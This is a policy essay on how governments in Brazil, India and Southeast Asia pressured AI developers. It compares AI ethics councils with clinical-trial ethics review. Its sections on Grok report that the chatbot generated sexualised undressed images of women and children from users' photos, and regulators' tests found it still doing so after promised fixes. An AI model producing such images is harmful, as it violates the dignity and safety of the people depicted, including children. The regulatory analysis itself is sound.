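In December 2024, the ANPD barred X, Elon Musk's social network, from using children's data to train AI, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). That September, after complaints in Europe, X had already suspended training Grok on the data of all EU users, adults as well as children.

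### Three countries block Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. The Brazilian regulator cited an estimate that Grok produced one sexualised image every minute over 24 hours.

Malaysia's communications regulator restricted access to Grok on 11 January, after sending notices to X on 3 January and xAI on 8 January, according to *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok* (Yusof, 2026). Indonesia had blocked the chatbot a day earlier. The two countries were the first to do so, the Associated Press reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Grok's safeguards had relied largely on users to report abuse after it happened, according to the Lowy Institute.

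The Philippines followed on 15 January and treated the undressing of people in photos as a cybercrime. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, all three governments presented their blocks as temporary and would restore access once X and xAI obeyed national law and added safeguards that worked before an image appeared.

Malaysia lifted its restriction on Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that the Philippines and Indonesia had also restored access by 26 January. However, ANTARA reported that the Indonesian ministry announced a conditional return on 1 February.

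X told Indonesia's communications minister in a letter that it had, among other steps, strengthened technical protection, limited some features and introduced a procedure for responding to incidents, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. The ministry promised to keep testing these measures and to block Grok again if they failed. xAI told the Philippines it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude all pornographic content, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

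These terms are hard for outsiders to judge. A limit on "some features" could mean that X removed the image editor or only that it started charging for the tool. A better agreement would have included a test that anyone could repeat, such as a set of photographs with requests that Grok must refuse every time.

### Whose pressure changed Grok?

In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

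Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok days before, and the blocks may have contributed to the worldwide change. But Britain's communications regulator and the attorney general of California, where xAI has its main offices, had also just opened investigations, and X had good reason to fear both. The timing fits pressure from any of these places, and only the company's internal messages could show which mattered most.

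The blocks probably had more to do with the commitments that X and xAI made to the three governments. Companies usually have a local reason for writing to a minister or promising a national version of a product. The EU's formal investigation is unlikely to explain what X agreed with Malaysia, because it opened only in late January, after that agreement.

Brazil is a useful comparison because it didn't block Grok. ANPD staff tested free versions of the chatbot between 9 and 16 January, using photographs of a colleague (ANPD, 2026). When they asked for a nude image of a named person without supplying a photo, Grok blurred the result and refused to remove the blur. But when they uploaded a photo, it showed the person in different clothes and in an intimate, sexualised setting.

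On 20 January, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X stop this. X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts, according to Firstpost. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* reports that on 11 February the three authorities found that X had supplied no evidence that its measures worked, and that preliminary tests suggested Grok was still producing the images.

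The ANPD and the consumer secretariat then ordered X to fix every version of Grok and gave it five working days to document the results. The prosecutors demanded monthly reports. It is unclear whether X complied.

Malaysia had restored access almost three weeks before the Brazilian finding. Either X had fixed Grok more thoroughly in Malaysia, or Malaysia had accepted X's assurances about a version of Grok that would have failed the Brazilian tests. Researchers could have found out by sending the same photos and requests to Grok from Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, São Paulo and London on the same day. If Grok refused equally often in all four cities, the blocks had probably not led to better protection for people in Malaysia and Indonesia than elsewhere.

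### India's warnings to X

India acted before anyone blocked Grok. After an opposition MP raised concerns, the IT ministry told X on 2 January to carry out a "comprehensive technical, procedural and governance-level review" of the chatbot, according to LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026).

X first answered that it was already "in compliance" with Indian law, according to an official quoted in LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law* (2026). The ministry called this inadequate and asked what X had done. By 11 January, government sources had told reporters that the company had accepted its mistake. About 3,500 pieces of content were no longer visible in India, according to LexisNexis' *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026).

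So India got a response in nine days without cutting off anyone's access. X may have taken the ministry seriously because India is such a large market. But blocking images after people have posted them helps the victims less than preventing Grok from making them. The account of X's change of course also comes from unnamed officials who had an interest in presenting it as a victory.

### The permission rule that lasted two weeks

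India had tried something much more ambitious on 1 March 2024, when its IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indians AI models that were "under-tested" or unreliable. According to Mondaq, platforms would also have had to warn users in a pop-up that the answers might be wrong.

The permission requirement came closer to the control that countries have over clinical trials than anything India did about Grok, because the government would have decided whether to allow a model before the public used it. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the requirement.

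The first version didn't define the terms that determined which models needed permission, and the minister's later comments didn't match the text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Every large language model is unreliable to some degree, so a strict official could have demanded an application for all of them.

Start-up founders objected loudly. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). The law firm AZB & Partners presumes that the ministry retreated because of the industry's concerns (*MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*, 2024). The ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight large platforms, all owned by American companies except ShareChat.

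*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the quick reversal as a sign that the government could adapt. This reading has some merit, because a vague permission rule might have hurt small Indian companies more than Google, which can afford lawyers. But the government could have defined its terms and exempted small firms instead of giving up the one requirement that would have let it stop a launch.

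The episode also shows how foreign developers can benefit from local opposition to a rule. An Indian start-up that builds on a foreign model has its own reasons to fight a rule that could delay the model, and a minister will find the start-up harder to ignore than a company in California. No developer is known to have asked for permission or withdrawn a model during those two weeks.

### Newer cases in Brazil

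The ANPD has become stronger since its dispute with Meta. It became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and ANPD (2026) announced in August that it had fined TikTok 153.7 million reais over its handling of children's data. The case wasn't about AI, but the sum equals more than eight years of the daily fine Meta faced in 2024. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also agreed to a plan to correct the problems.

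After suspending live broadcasts on the chat platform Discord, the ANPD also planned to check whether OpenAI's ChatGPT and other services were following Brazil's internet rules (Panho, 2026, *Novo 'xerife' das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT*). Its monitoring plan covers transparency, default settings and the spread of intimate images without consent. The monitoring is meant to prepare for later enforcement, and it doesn't yet show that OpenAI has changed anything.

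Courts can also act. In early November 2026, a São Paulo court granted press associations an injunction against Meta, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Justiça barra exigência da Meta sobre uso de conteúdo jornalístico* (2026). The order bars Meta from restricting or punishing news outlets that refuse it unlimited use of their articles to train AI. InfoMoney's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026) adds that Meta had required outlets to accept its terms to stay on its platforms. The injunction is provisional, so Meta could still win, but the associations got it without waiting for a regulator.

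The ANPD is still slow to reach final decisions. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), proceedings to penalise companies took an average of 609 days. It issued its emergency order to Meta six days after the privacy policy took effect, but that order left the main legal question to be decided later. The agency began with 36 posts, more than most bioethics committees have, and relied on staff borrowed from other public bodies. It expected 213 temporary employees in 2026 and has a further 200 permanent posts to fill.

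### The cases side by side

| Case | Who acted, and how | Demand | Time | What the company did | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Data protection authority: suspension, backed by daily fines | Stop training AI on users' posts | 59 days to an agreed plan | Better notices, easier opt-out, no data from minors | Brazil |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Communications ministry: block | Prevent sexual images made without consent | About three weeks | Listed new safeguards in a letter | Unclear |
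| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications regulator: notices, then block | Same | 12 days | Confirmed new safeguards | Unclear |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | National authorities: block | Same | At most 11 days | Promised to exclude pornographic content | Philippines |
| Grok, India, 2026 | IT ministry: formal direction | Review Grok and stop the abuse | 9 days | Promised to comply; about 3,500 items blocked | Unclear |
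| Grok, Brazil, 2026 | Three public bodies: recommendation, then orders | Same as Indonesia | Unresolved after 22 days | Deleted posts, but Grok apparently still made images | None confirmed |
| Untested models, India, 2024 | IT ministry: advisory | Get permission before launch | Dropped after 14 days | Nothing known | None |

These cases probably over-represent successes, because a ministry that blocks a chatbot makes international news, while a regulator may prefer not to mention a letter that went unanswered. Even here, the first attempt often failed. Malaysia sent notices that didn't solve the problem, then restricted Grok, and Brazil's recommendation didn't work either.

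The harms were also unusually easy to discover. Anyone could read Meta's privacy policy, and many of Grok's images appeared on a public social network. The malaria chatbot's wrong doses would be much harder to catch because it gives them in private. Officials could also act under existing laws on personal data and sexual images, but they might lack a legal basis for acting against bad medical advice.

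In most of these cases, legislators, consumer groups and journalists raised concerns, and regulators, ministries or judges then used their powers. The ANPD's advisory council in Brazil was the closest thing to an ethics council, but it doesn't appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the Meta case or in the agency's technical note on Grok. Its members may have given advice informally, but the agency's staff did the tests and its directors signed the order to Meta.

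### Revenue, dependence and the option to leave

A developer's revenue from a middle-income country may be too small to justify an expensive change. Suppose two million people there use a chatbot and 3% of them pay $5 a month. The company takes in $3.6 million a year. If the government demands a special version of the model that costs $10 million to build and test, the company would do better to leave, even if it cares somewhat about its reputation.

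The demands that succeeded required much less than that. Meta could reuse notices it had written for Europeans, and xAI had to restrict an image tool that was already embarrassing it worldwide. Three blocks within a week also made it more likely that other governments would follow. A small country acting alone can't rely on others joining it when its complaint is about, say, a chatbot's poor performance in a local language.

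Grok was also fairly easy to block because people could switch to another chatbot the same afternoon. Blocking a model that hospitals, banks and schools have built into their daily work would be far more disruptive. A ministry therefore loses some of its freedom to act as more people depend on a service, although the developer also has more income to lose. The ministry is in a much better position if local firms can move to a competing model in a week than if the move would take a year.

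Meta partially withdrew from Brazil by suspending its AI features there, which it told the news site TechCrunch it was doing while it answered the ANPD's questions. The company may simply have wanted to avoid breaking the order, but taking tools away from users could also have put pressure on the regulator to settle. If that was the aim, it had limited success, because the ANPD kept the training suspended until it had a plan with dates.

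Drug companies can leave too, as some sponsors did in India, but an AI developer can withdraw a chatbot from a country and restore it much faster than a sponsor can stop and restart a clinical trial. This makes the threat of withdrawal easier for the developer to carry out, and a temporary block less damaging for users. Neither withdrawal nor blocking works well once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the developer can't take those copies back and blocking its website doesn't affect them.

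### Pressure from Washington

Most frontier developers are American, so a dispute with one can become a dispute with the US government. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, and added that "we won't allow that to happen" (Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam all belong to APEC.

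Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that Trump opposes "globalist regulation", where the other report has "robust". An objection to "globalist" rules would be aimed mainly at international bodies, while an objection to "robust" rules would also cover Vietnam's AI law or an order from a Malaysian regulator. A recording would settle which word he used. In both versions he went on to reject anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and said that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

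The United States also controls access to the advanced American AI chips these countries want. Days before the speech, its Commerce Department issued a rule on licences for the chips that affects data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop China from using American chips through other countries, and there is no reason to think it was a punishment for how these countries had treated Grok. But a government that needs US permission to equip its data centres may hesitate to confront an American developer.

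The United States can also use trade policy to put pressure on other governments. In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised not to discriminate against American digital services. That promise shouldn't prevent a regulator from enforcing the same rule against every company. But nearly all the companies covered by a rule on frontier models might be American, so Washington could easily allege discrimination. American trade officials also opened an investigation in July 2025 into Brazil's practices, including its treatment of digital trade.

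Malaysia and Brazil were not entirely deterred from acting. Malaysia restricted Grok less than three months after signing its agreement, and Brazil issued its orders to X while its trade relations with the United States were strained. The United States is not known to have punished any country for acting against Grok. But sexual images of children are perhaps the worst issue on which to defend an American company, so these cases are weak evidence of how the United States would respond if Indonesia required a licence for every new model.

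Threats that work may never become public, but comparing drafts of AI laws from before and after trade talks could show whether a ministry dropped a licensing requirement or a duty to disclose test results.

### What do agreements with developers give a government?

A government can also negotiate with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make agreements with governments, which can include cheaper access, training for teachers and officials, or local data storage. These are useful, but they don't by themselves give the state any say over how a model behaves.

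A purchase contract gives a government more leverage over an AI developer than a memorandum of understanding does, because the government can stop paying if the company doesn't deliver what it promised. A memorandum usually records what the two sides hope to do, and neither can sue if the other loses interest. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, is not legally binding. Most middle-income countries are unlikely to get tougher terms in a similar document, because Britain has its own AI safety institute and a much larger market than they do.

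An agreement's wording also affects how easily officials can enforce it. A ministry would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to "cooperate on safety". The agreement could instead require the company to report any pattern of dangerous medical answers within three days of finding it, or forfeit a month's fees. Officials could then check whether the company had complied, though they would still need some way to learn what it had found.

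The commitments that came out of the confrontations were better than a memorandum in one respect, since in both cases the authority had stopped something the company wanted to do and could do so again. Meta's plan in Brazil had a 30-day notice period, and the ANPD could suspend the training again. X's letter to Indonesia was much vaguer, but the ministry could still impose another block.

A friendly agreement with a foreign AI developer can make enforcement harder. An education ministry that has given thousands of teachers free access to the developer's chatbot has a reason to oppose blocking it, and may also want the company to renew the offer next year. An ethics council would need to see the agreement to know about these conflicts, and governments don't always publish such agreements.

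## Does the comparison with clinical trials hold for AI, and what could strengthen a council?

The comparison holds fairly well when researchers study an AI tool in a clinic, but poorly when people use a chatbot on their own phones. A drug company has to ask the host country for permission to start a trial there. It must also show proof of ethics review when it applies to sell the drug in the United States. A frontier AI developer can usually launch a chatbot without doing either. Government contracts, joint reviews and a regulator that has to respond to the council's advice could partly make up for the lack of these requirements.

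### What a host country can withhold

A sponsor that wants to test a malaria drug in Ghana needs local patients, doctors and a hospital, and the country can withhold access to them until an ethics committee approves the trial. A chatbot's developer needs none of these, so people in Ghana may have asked the chatbot thousands of questions before any official has heard of it.

| | What it needs locally | Prior permission | What reviewers can examine | Who can stop it |
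|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Patients, doctors, a hospital | Ethics committee, usually also the medicines regulator | A written protocol | Sponsor, hospital or regulator |
| Study of an AI tool in clinics | The same | Ethics committee, sometimes other bodies | A study plan, though the tool may change | Clinics or developer |
| Chatbot on a phone | Users with an internet connection | Rarely any, though some countries require registration or notice | What the developer publishes, and the reviewers' own tests | Developer, or a regulator that blocks it |
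| Downloaded model | Someone with a suitable computer | Rarely any | The model itself | The people running it |

A trial protocol specifies who will receive which drug, at what dose and for how long, and the sponsor normally has to seek approval again before changing it. A chatbot has no such protocol, and people may use the same model to understand a child's fever or to draft a complaint to a landlord. A council can't review every use, so it has to choose a few that could do serious harm.

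AI tools can change even during a formal study. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used at 15 clinics in Nairobi owned by a company called Penda. A language model reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious problems. In the first month, Penda adjusted the model's instructions and the threshold for warnings, and rewrote code to speed up the tool's responses. These were sensible responses to clinicians' complaints, but a sponsor that changed a drug's dose in the first month of a trial would normally need new approval.

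When a model runs from downloaded weights, a council has no supplier to address. To stop the model from giving the wrong malaria dose, the council would have to find every clinic and app maker using a copy. But a university can test a downloaded model without asking anyone, and the results stay valid for that copy until someone changes it.

### How committees borrow force from abroad

The most important difference between clinical trials and AI is that foreign regulators give drug companies a reason to seek a local ethics committee's approval. Companies often test drugs in poorer countries so that they can sell them in richer ones, where regulators want to know whether an ethics committee reviewed the trial. A committee with two staff and no lawyers can therefore matter to a company worth billions.

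The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines agency, has a rule of this kind, 21 CFR 312.120. It covers foreign trials that a company runs without first filing an investigational new drug application, which it would need for testing an unapproved drug on people in the United States. Under the rule, as published by the FDA (2008), such a trial can support an application to sell a drug only if it was well designed and met these conditions:

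1. An independent ethics committee approved the trial before it started and continued to review it.
2. Participants gave informed consent, with an exception for some life-threatening emergencies.
3. The FDA can check the data by inspecting the site if it needs to.

The company must give the FDA the committee's name and address and a summary of its decision. It must also keep records of the members' names and qualifications in case the agency asks for them. If the committee never really met, the company could have trouble with its American application years later. The FDA estimated that about 575 trials a year fell under the rule and supported some 115 applications.

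The power that committees get from the FDA's rule is limited. The rule doesn't require the committee to be in the host country, so the host's own law has to require that. The FDA can also waive the rule's conditions if it thinks this would benefit public health.

Host countries don't control the terms either. Before 2008, these trials had to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, or the host country's laws, whichever protected participants better. The FDA replaced this requirement with good clinical practice, a standard for running trials, partly because the declaration might change in ways that conflicted with American law. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reported that health advocates thought the change weakened ethical protections.

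They had a point, because countries with strict laws lost a clause that had given those laws weight in the United States. But ethics committees probably gained, because companies now had to send the FDA evidence of a committee's review, which they had not always done before. According to FDA (2012) guidance, the rule is meant to ensure reliable data as well as protect participants, so the agency has its own reasons to enforce it.

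Medical journals provide similar support. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes rules that many leading journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, researchers should get approval from an independent local, regional or national review body and be ready to show editors the documents. Editors can still object to a study that a committee approved. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) adds that journals may reject a paper that uses data from a low- or middle-income country but has no local authors. ICMJE can't enforce these rules at journals outside its membership, so a determined researcher can probably find somewhere to publish.

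### Is there anything similar for AI?

Some of this force also applies when a developer wants to publish research on patients. OpenAI funded the Nairobi study and took part in the analysis. The study had approval from a Kenyan ethics committee, the health ministry, the country's Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County, and a licence from the national research commission. The researchers left out Penda's only clinic outside Nairobi County because they had sought approval for that county alone.

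But the ethics committee was reviewing the research, and Penda had decided to introduce the tool as part of its normal work to improve care. The committee required no extra consent from patients, partly because the study didn't change the care they would have received. If the committee had refused approval, Penda and OpenAI would have struggled to publish the results, but Penda might still have used the tool. A company that doesn't want to publish has even less reason to apply for ethics review.

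The closest European parallel is probably *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, which covers tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions. Before such a test, the developer must submit a plan to the authority in the member state concerned. Any ethical review that EU or national law requires still applies, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. This helps people who take part in tests in Europe, whereas the FDA's rule is useful to Ghana because it also applies to trials there.

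It is unclear whether any American law or company policy makes an AI model's launch in the United States conditional on ethics review in the countries where the developer tested it. Such a rule would also have less effect than the FDA's, because a drug company may need data from foreign patients to win approval, while a developer can launch a chatbot in California without any data from Kenya.

Regulators in a rich market could still give AI councils some power at little cost. The FDA estimated that its rule would cost the whole drug industry about $552,000 a year, based on 32 hours of paperwork per trial at $30 an hour. The EU could similarly refuse to accept results from tests of medical AI on people abroad unless a local ethics committee had reviewed the tests. Companies that wanted to use the results in Europe would then need local review. This wouldn't help with the malaria chatbot unless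 its developer had run such a test.

### When an opinion takes twenty weeks

The median bioethics committee in the survey by Köhler and colleagues met eight times a year, or once every six and a half weeks. Suppose an AI ethics council meets as often and needs three meetings to produce an opinion: one to hear about the problem, one to discuss a draft and one to approve it. The opinion would take 13 weeks if the question arrived just before a meeting and about 20 if it arrived just after one.

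Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, 21 to 25 weeks later. A council that started work the day Fable 5 came out could have needed almost all of that time to issue an opinion. It would probably start later, because users need time to notice a fault and report it. If that took two months, an opinion that took another 20 weeks would appear after Fable 5.2. A quarter of the committees in the survey met fewer than four times a year, and at that pace three meetings take nearly ten months or more.

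A council's opinion on one version of a chatbot might still be useful after a new version appears, since the new one can have the same fault and some local firms may keep using the old one. The opinion would be more useful if it set out a test instead of judging a particular version. For example, the council could write 100 questions about malaria doses for children of different weights, with the correct answers, and say how many a chatbot must get right. Its staff could then repeat the test on each new model without waiting for the council to meet.

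A council could also let its chair and two or three members issue urgent warnings between meetings. This would cost little and be much faster, but it would give a lot of power to the chair, whom a minister may have appointed. Requiring the full council to confirm or withdraw each warning at its next meeting would reduce that risk.

### Making the regulator answer

A law could require a regulator to reply publicly to the council's advice within 30 days, stating what it will do and why. Federal agencies had to reply to the American commission of the early 1980s within 180 days, though that deadline would be too slow for AI.

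If the council issued two opinions a year, the median in the bioethics survey, and each reply took an official two weeks, the duty to reply would take only four weeks of one person's time a year. The council would have to limit itself to important questions, because a regulator with a small staff couldn't answer fifty letters properly.

The main objection is that a regulator can reply without doing anything. But a permanent council, unlike the temporary American commission, could at least keep asking, and a parliamentary committee could question a regulator that missed the deadline. Even if the regulator replied that it had no power over the company, the reply would be useful, because parliament would then know what power was missing.

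### Ethics conditions in government contracts

A government can more easily impose conditions on an AI service it pays for than on a free chatbot. Since 2020, for example, Canada's federal departments have had to assess the likely impact of new automated decision systems, including ones they buy, before using them. An ethics council in a middle-income country could draft conditions for health AI contracts, such as tests in local languages and notice before the supplier replaces the model.

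The Nairobi study used a technique that would help with these tests. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so the tool read their notes and logged warnings without showing them to the clinicians. A health ministry could run each new version this way for a few weeks and have doctors check the warnings before any clinician relied on them. Bad advice wouldn't put patients at risk during the test, though the ministry would still have to protect their data.

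Checking the answers takes skilled people. If a ministry tested a chatbot on 500 medical questions and two nurses each spent five minutes on every answer, the work would take about 83 nurse-hours for one language and more than 400 for five. Testing two new versions a year in all five languages would take one nurse about five months. The conditions might also raise the price or persuade some companies not to bid.

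The ministry should also choose the assessors. In the Nairobi study, OpenAI selected the 108 doctors who rated the quality of care, 29 of them from Kenya. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had used the tool, a good safeguard against bias. But a supplier that picks the assessors can still influence a test, for instance by choosing people who know little about local medicine.

The main objection to relying on contracts is that they cover only what the government buys. They would protect a patient at a public clinic whose nurse uses the chatbot, but not a parent who asks the free version at home. A ministry that depends on the service may also be reluctant to enforce the contract's conditions.

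### Reviewing a model together

Several countries could review a model jointly, as African countries have done with vaccine trials. The World Health Organization set up the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF) in 2006 to bring together national medicines regulators and ethics committees. In *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research*, Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries (2023) call it the only working system of its kind they know of.

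A joint review works roughly as follows:

1. The sponsor accepts the forum's rules on procedure, openness and communication.
2. Reviewers from the countries that would host the trial meet and assess it with shared forms and criteria, with help from outside experts.
3. They issue a joint decision.
4. Each country's ethics committee accepts the decision or keeps its country out of the trial.

Countries can discuss a trial together and still review it separately. In February 2015, regulators and ethics committees from Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda met in Arusha for two days to discuss trials of an Ebola vaccine. The sponsor answered questions, including some from the FDA, and the regulators agreed on a deadline for their decisions. Each country then did its own review, according to *Implementation of accelerated research*.

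Joint review isn't always quick. For a COVID-19 vaccine trial, AVAREF aimed to finish within ten working days, and 12 of the 14 countries reached a decision in less than 25 days. Some countries sent the sponsor extra questions outside the joint process, including ones it had already answered. *The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)* (Akanmori, Mukanga and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the Ebola epidemic, joint reviews took one to three months and reviews by individual countries took two to three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the individual reviews covered small early trials while the joint ones covered trials in four or five countries. Still, delay led one sponsor to withdraw an application, because the vaccine's shelf life ran out before approval.

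The trials also needed oversight beyond approval. Akanmori and colleagues report that only one country inspected its trial sites beforehand, and that the training meant to help the others did not take place as planned. An AI review could fail in the same way if countries agreed on conditions for a chatbot and nobody later checked its answers.

A small country might do better with what AVAREF calls an assisted review, in which outside experts help but the country makes its own decision. Guinea approved a large Ebola vaccine trial this way in two weeks. An AI ethics council with no engineers could borrow two from a neighbouring country to test a chatbot, then make its own decision.

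The forum has also lasted. Between 2023 and 2025 it took on more work on vaccines for new diseases and coordinated a joint review of an mpox vaccine, according to *Vaccine-Preventable Disease Control in the WHO African Region*. An AI version would need a similar permanent host to arrange meetings, maintain the tests and pay for travel.

Mistrust is the most common objection. Rahimzadeh and colleagues held discussions with twelve people who worked with ethics committees in several regions. Many feared that a shared international system would override local judgement, especially when sponsors came from rich countries. AVAREF partly addresses this concern by letting each country opt out. The opt-out also explains some of the delays, because a country that can refuse has a reason to ask its own questions.

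A more basic problem is that an AI developer could ignore an invitation to joint review and keep its chatbot online, whereas the sponsor came to Arusha because it couldn't start a trial without these countries' permission. Joint review would therefore work best among countries whose regulators can block a service or whose ministries are buying it. It would combine the leverage they already have, which may be enough to bring the developer to the review if ten small markets together are worth its time.

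### Using work done for larger markets

A council can save time by asking for documents a developer already prepared for a larger market. For example, a testing plan under the EU AI Act describes the test's methods, population, location, duration and monitoring. A council in Senegal could use the plan to check whether the test included French speakers with low literacy, or only patients at European hospitals.

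During the Ebola trials, African regulators and ethics committees had little human data on the vaccines, so they exchanged information with foreign regulators that had already received applications for them. Confidentiality agreements protected the companies' secrets. To do the same, an AI council would need a few days of reading and some legal advice on a similar agreement.

A council risks accepting a foreign test that doesn't fit local conditions. For example, a chatbot may give good medical advice in English but poor advice in Hausa. The council could translate a sample of the original questions and compare the error rates. If the model got 4% of the answers wrong in English and 20% in Hausa, the council would have a specific fault to raise with the developer. The comparison would also cost far less than designing a new test.

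The developer may also refuse to share unpublished documents, since the council has no legal right to them. A regulator or a purchasing ministry could demand them more effectively. If the EU relaxed its requirements, councils elsewhere could lose access to the documents without a say in the decision.

### Could poorer countries shape the rules?

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) rejects the assumption that countries in the global South can play only a marginal part in governing advanced AI. It points out that developers may want to use data centres in these countries, or hire workers there to rate models' answers during training. A government could attach conditions to both. This gives it some leverage, but less than control over a trial's patients does, because a developer can often move the work to another country.

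Their other argument rests on the history of treaties. Non-aligned countries pushed for changes in how the nuclear non-proliferation treaty worked, and India helped ensure that the Paris climate agreement expected rich countries to lead in cutting emissions. In the closest precedent for AI, African countries challenged the patent rules that kept foreign companies' medicines expensive during the AIDS crisis. In 2001, members of the World Trade Organization declared that those rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

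That campaign succeeded partly because other manufacturers could make cheap copies of the drugs. A country can't copy a closed AI model, though switching to a downloadable one may be nearly as good. International rules also take years to negotiate, while developers replace their models within months. The delay matters less if the rules set lasting duties, such as reporting serious errors to every country where people use a model.

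Abungu and colleagues focus mainly on AI that could cause a global catastrophe. Their examples include Singapore, which is rich, and India, which has an enormous market, so their case is weaker for Malawi. They also concede that their proposals for regulating modified open models need well-resourced government agencies, which most of these countries have lacked. An ethics council could help at modest cost by giving diplomats well-documented cases of harm, but the diplomats would still face US opposition to strict AI rules.

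### Would the staff be more useful in a regulator?

Critics can make a strong practical case that a separate ethics council wastes scarce staff. All of these remedies need people who can test AI models, and few such people will work for a government salary. If a country splits the ones it can hire between a council and a regulator, and the council finds a fault in a chatbot, the regulator will probably repeat the tests before issuing an order. The country then pays for the same work twice. Brazil's data protection authority avoided this by having its own staff test Grok.

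Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say whether a standing national ethics committee suits every country. A government can instead appoint a temporary committee for a particular question, or consider ethics when it assesses a new health technology. They still think a permanent committee is likely to be more consistent and accountable, and that its members can learn over time and work more easily with similar bodies abroad. These advantages depend on the committee continuing to meet, which many bioethics committees have struggled to do.

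A better argument for a separate council is that regulators have conflicts of interest. An official in a ministry that promotes AI will find it hard to criticise the minister's contract with a frontier developer. A council with secure terms and the right to publish could criticise it more easily. The council would also take few engineers from the regulator, because most of its members would be people such as a nurse, a philosopher and a patients' representative, who can serve part-time.

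The council and the regulator compete mainly for technical staff, whom they could share. The regulator could employ all six testers, and the law could give the council the right to request a fixed number of tests each year and publish the results. The requests would need a deadline, because the regulator might otherwise leave them until last. France's bioethics and digital ethics committees already share their administration.

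Another option is to add AI to an existing bioethics committee's mandate. This avoids the cost of a new secretariat and may suit questions about AI in medicine. But a typical committee has only half the staff it says it needs, and one that spends most of its meetings reviewing research would have little time to consider chatbots. A country that can afford only one technical team should probably put it in the regulator, which can act on the team's findings, and guarantee the council access to the team.
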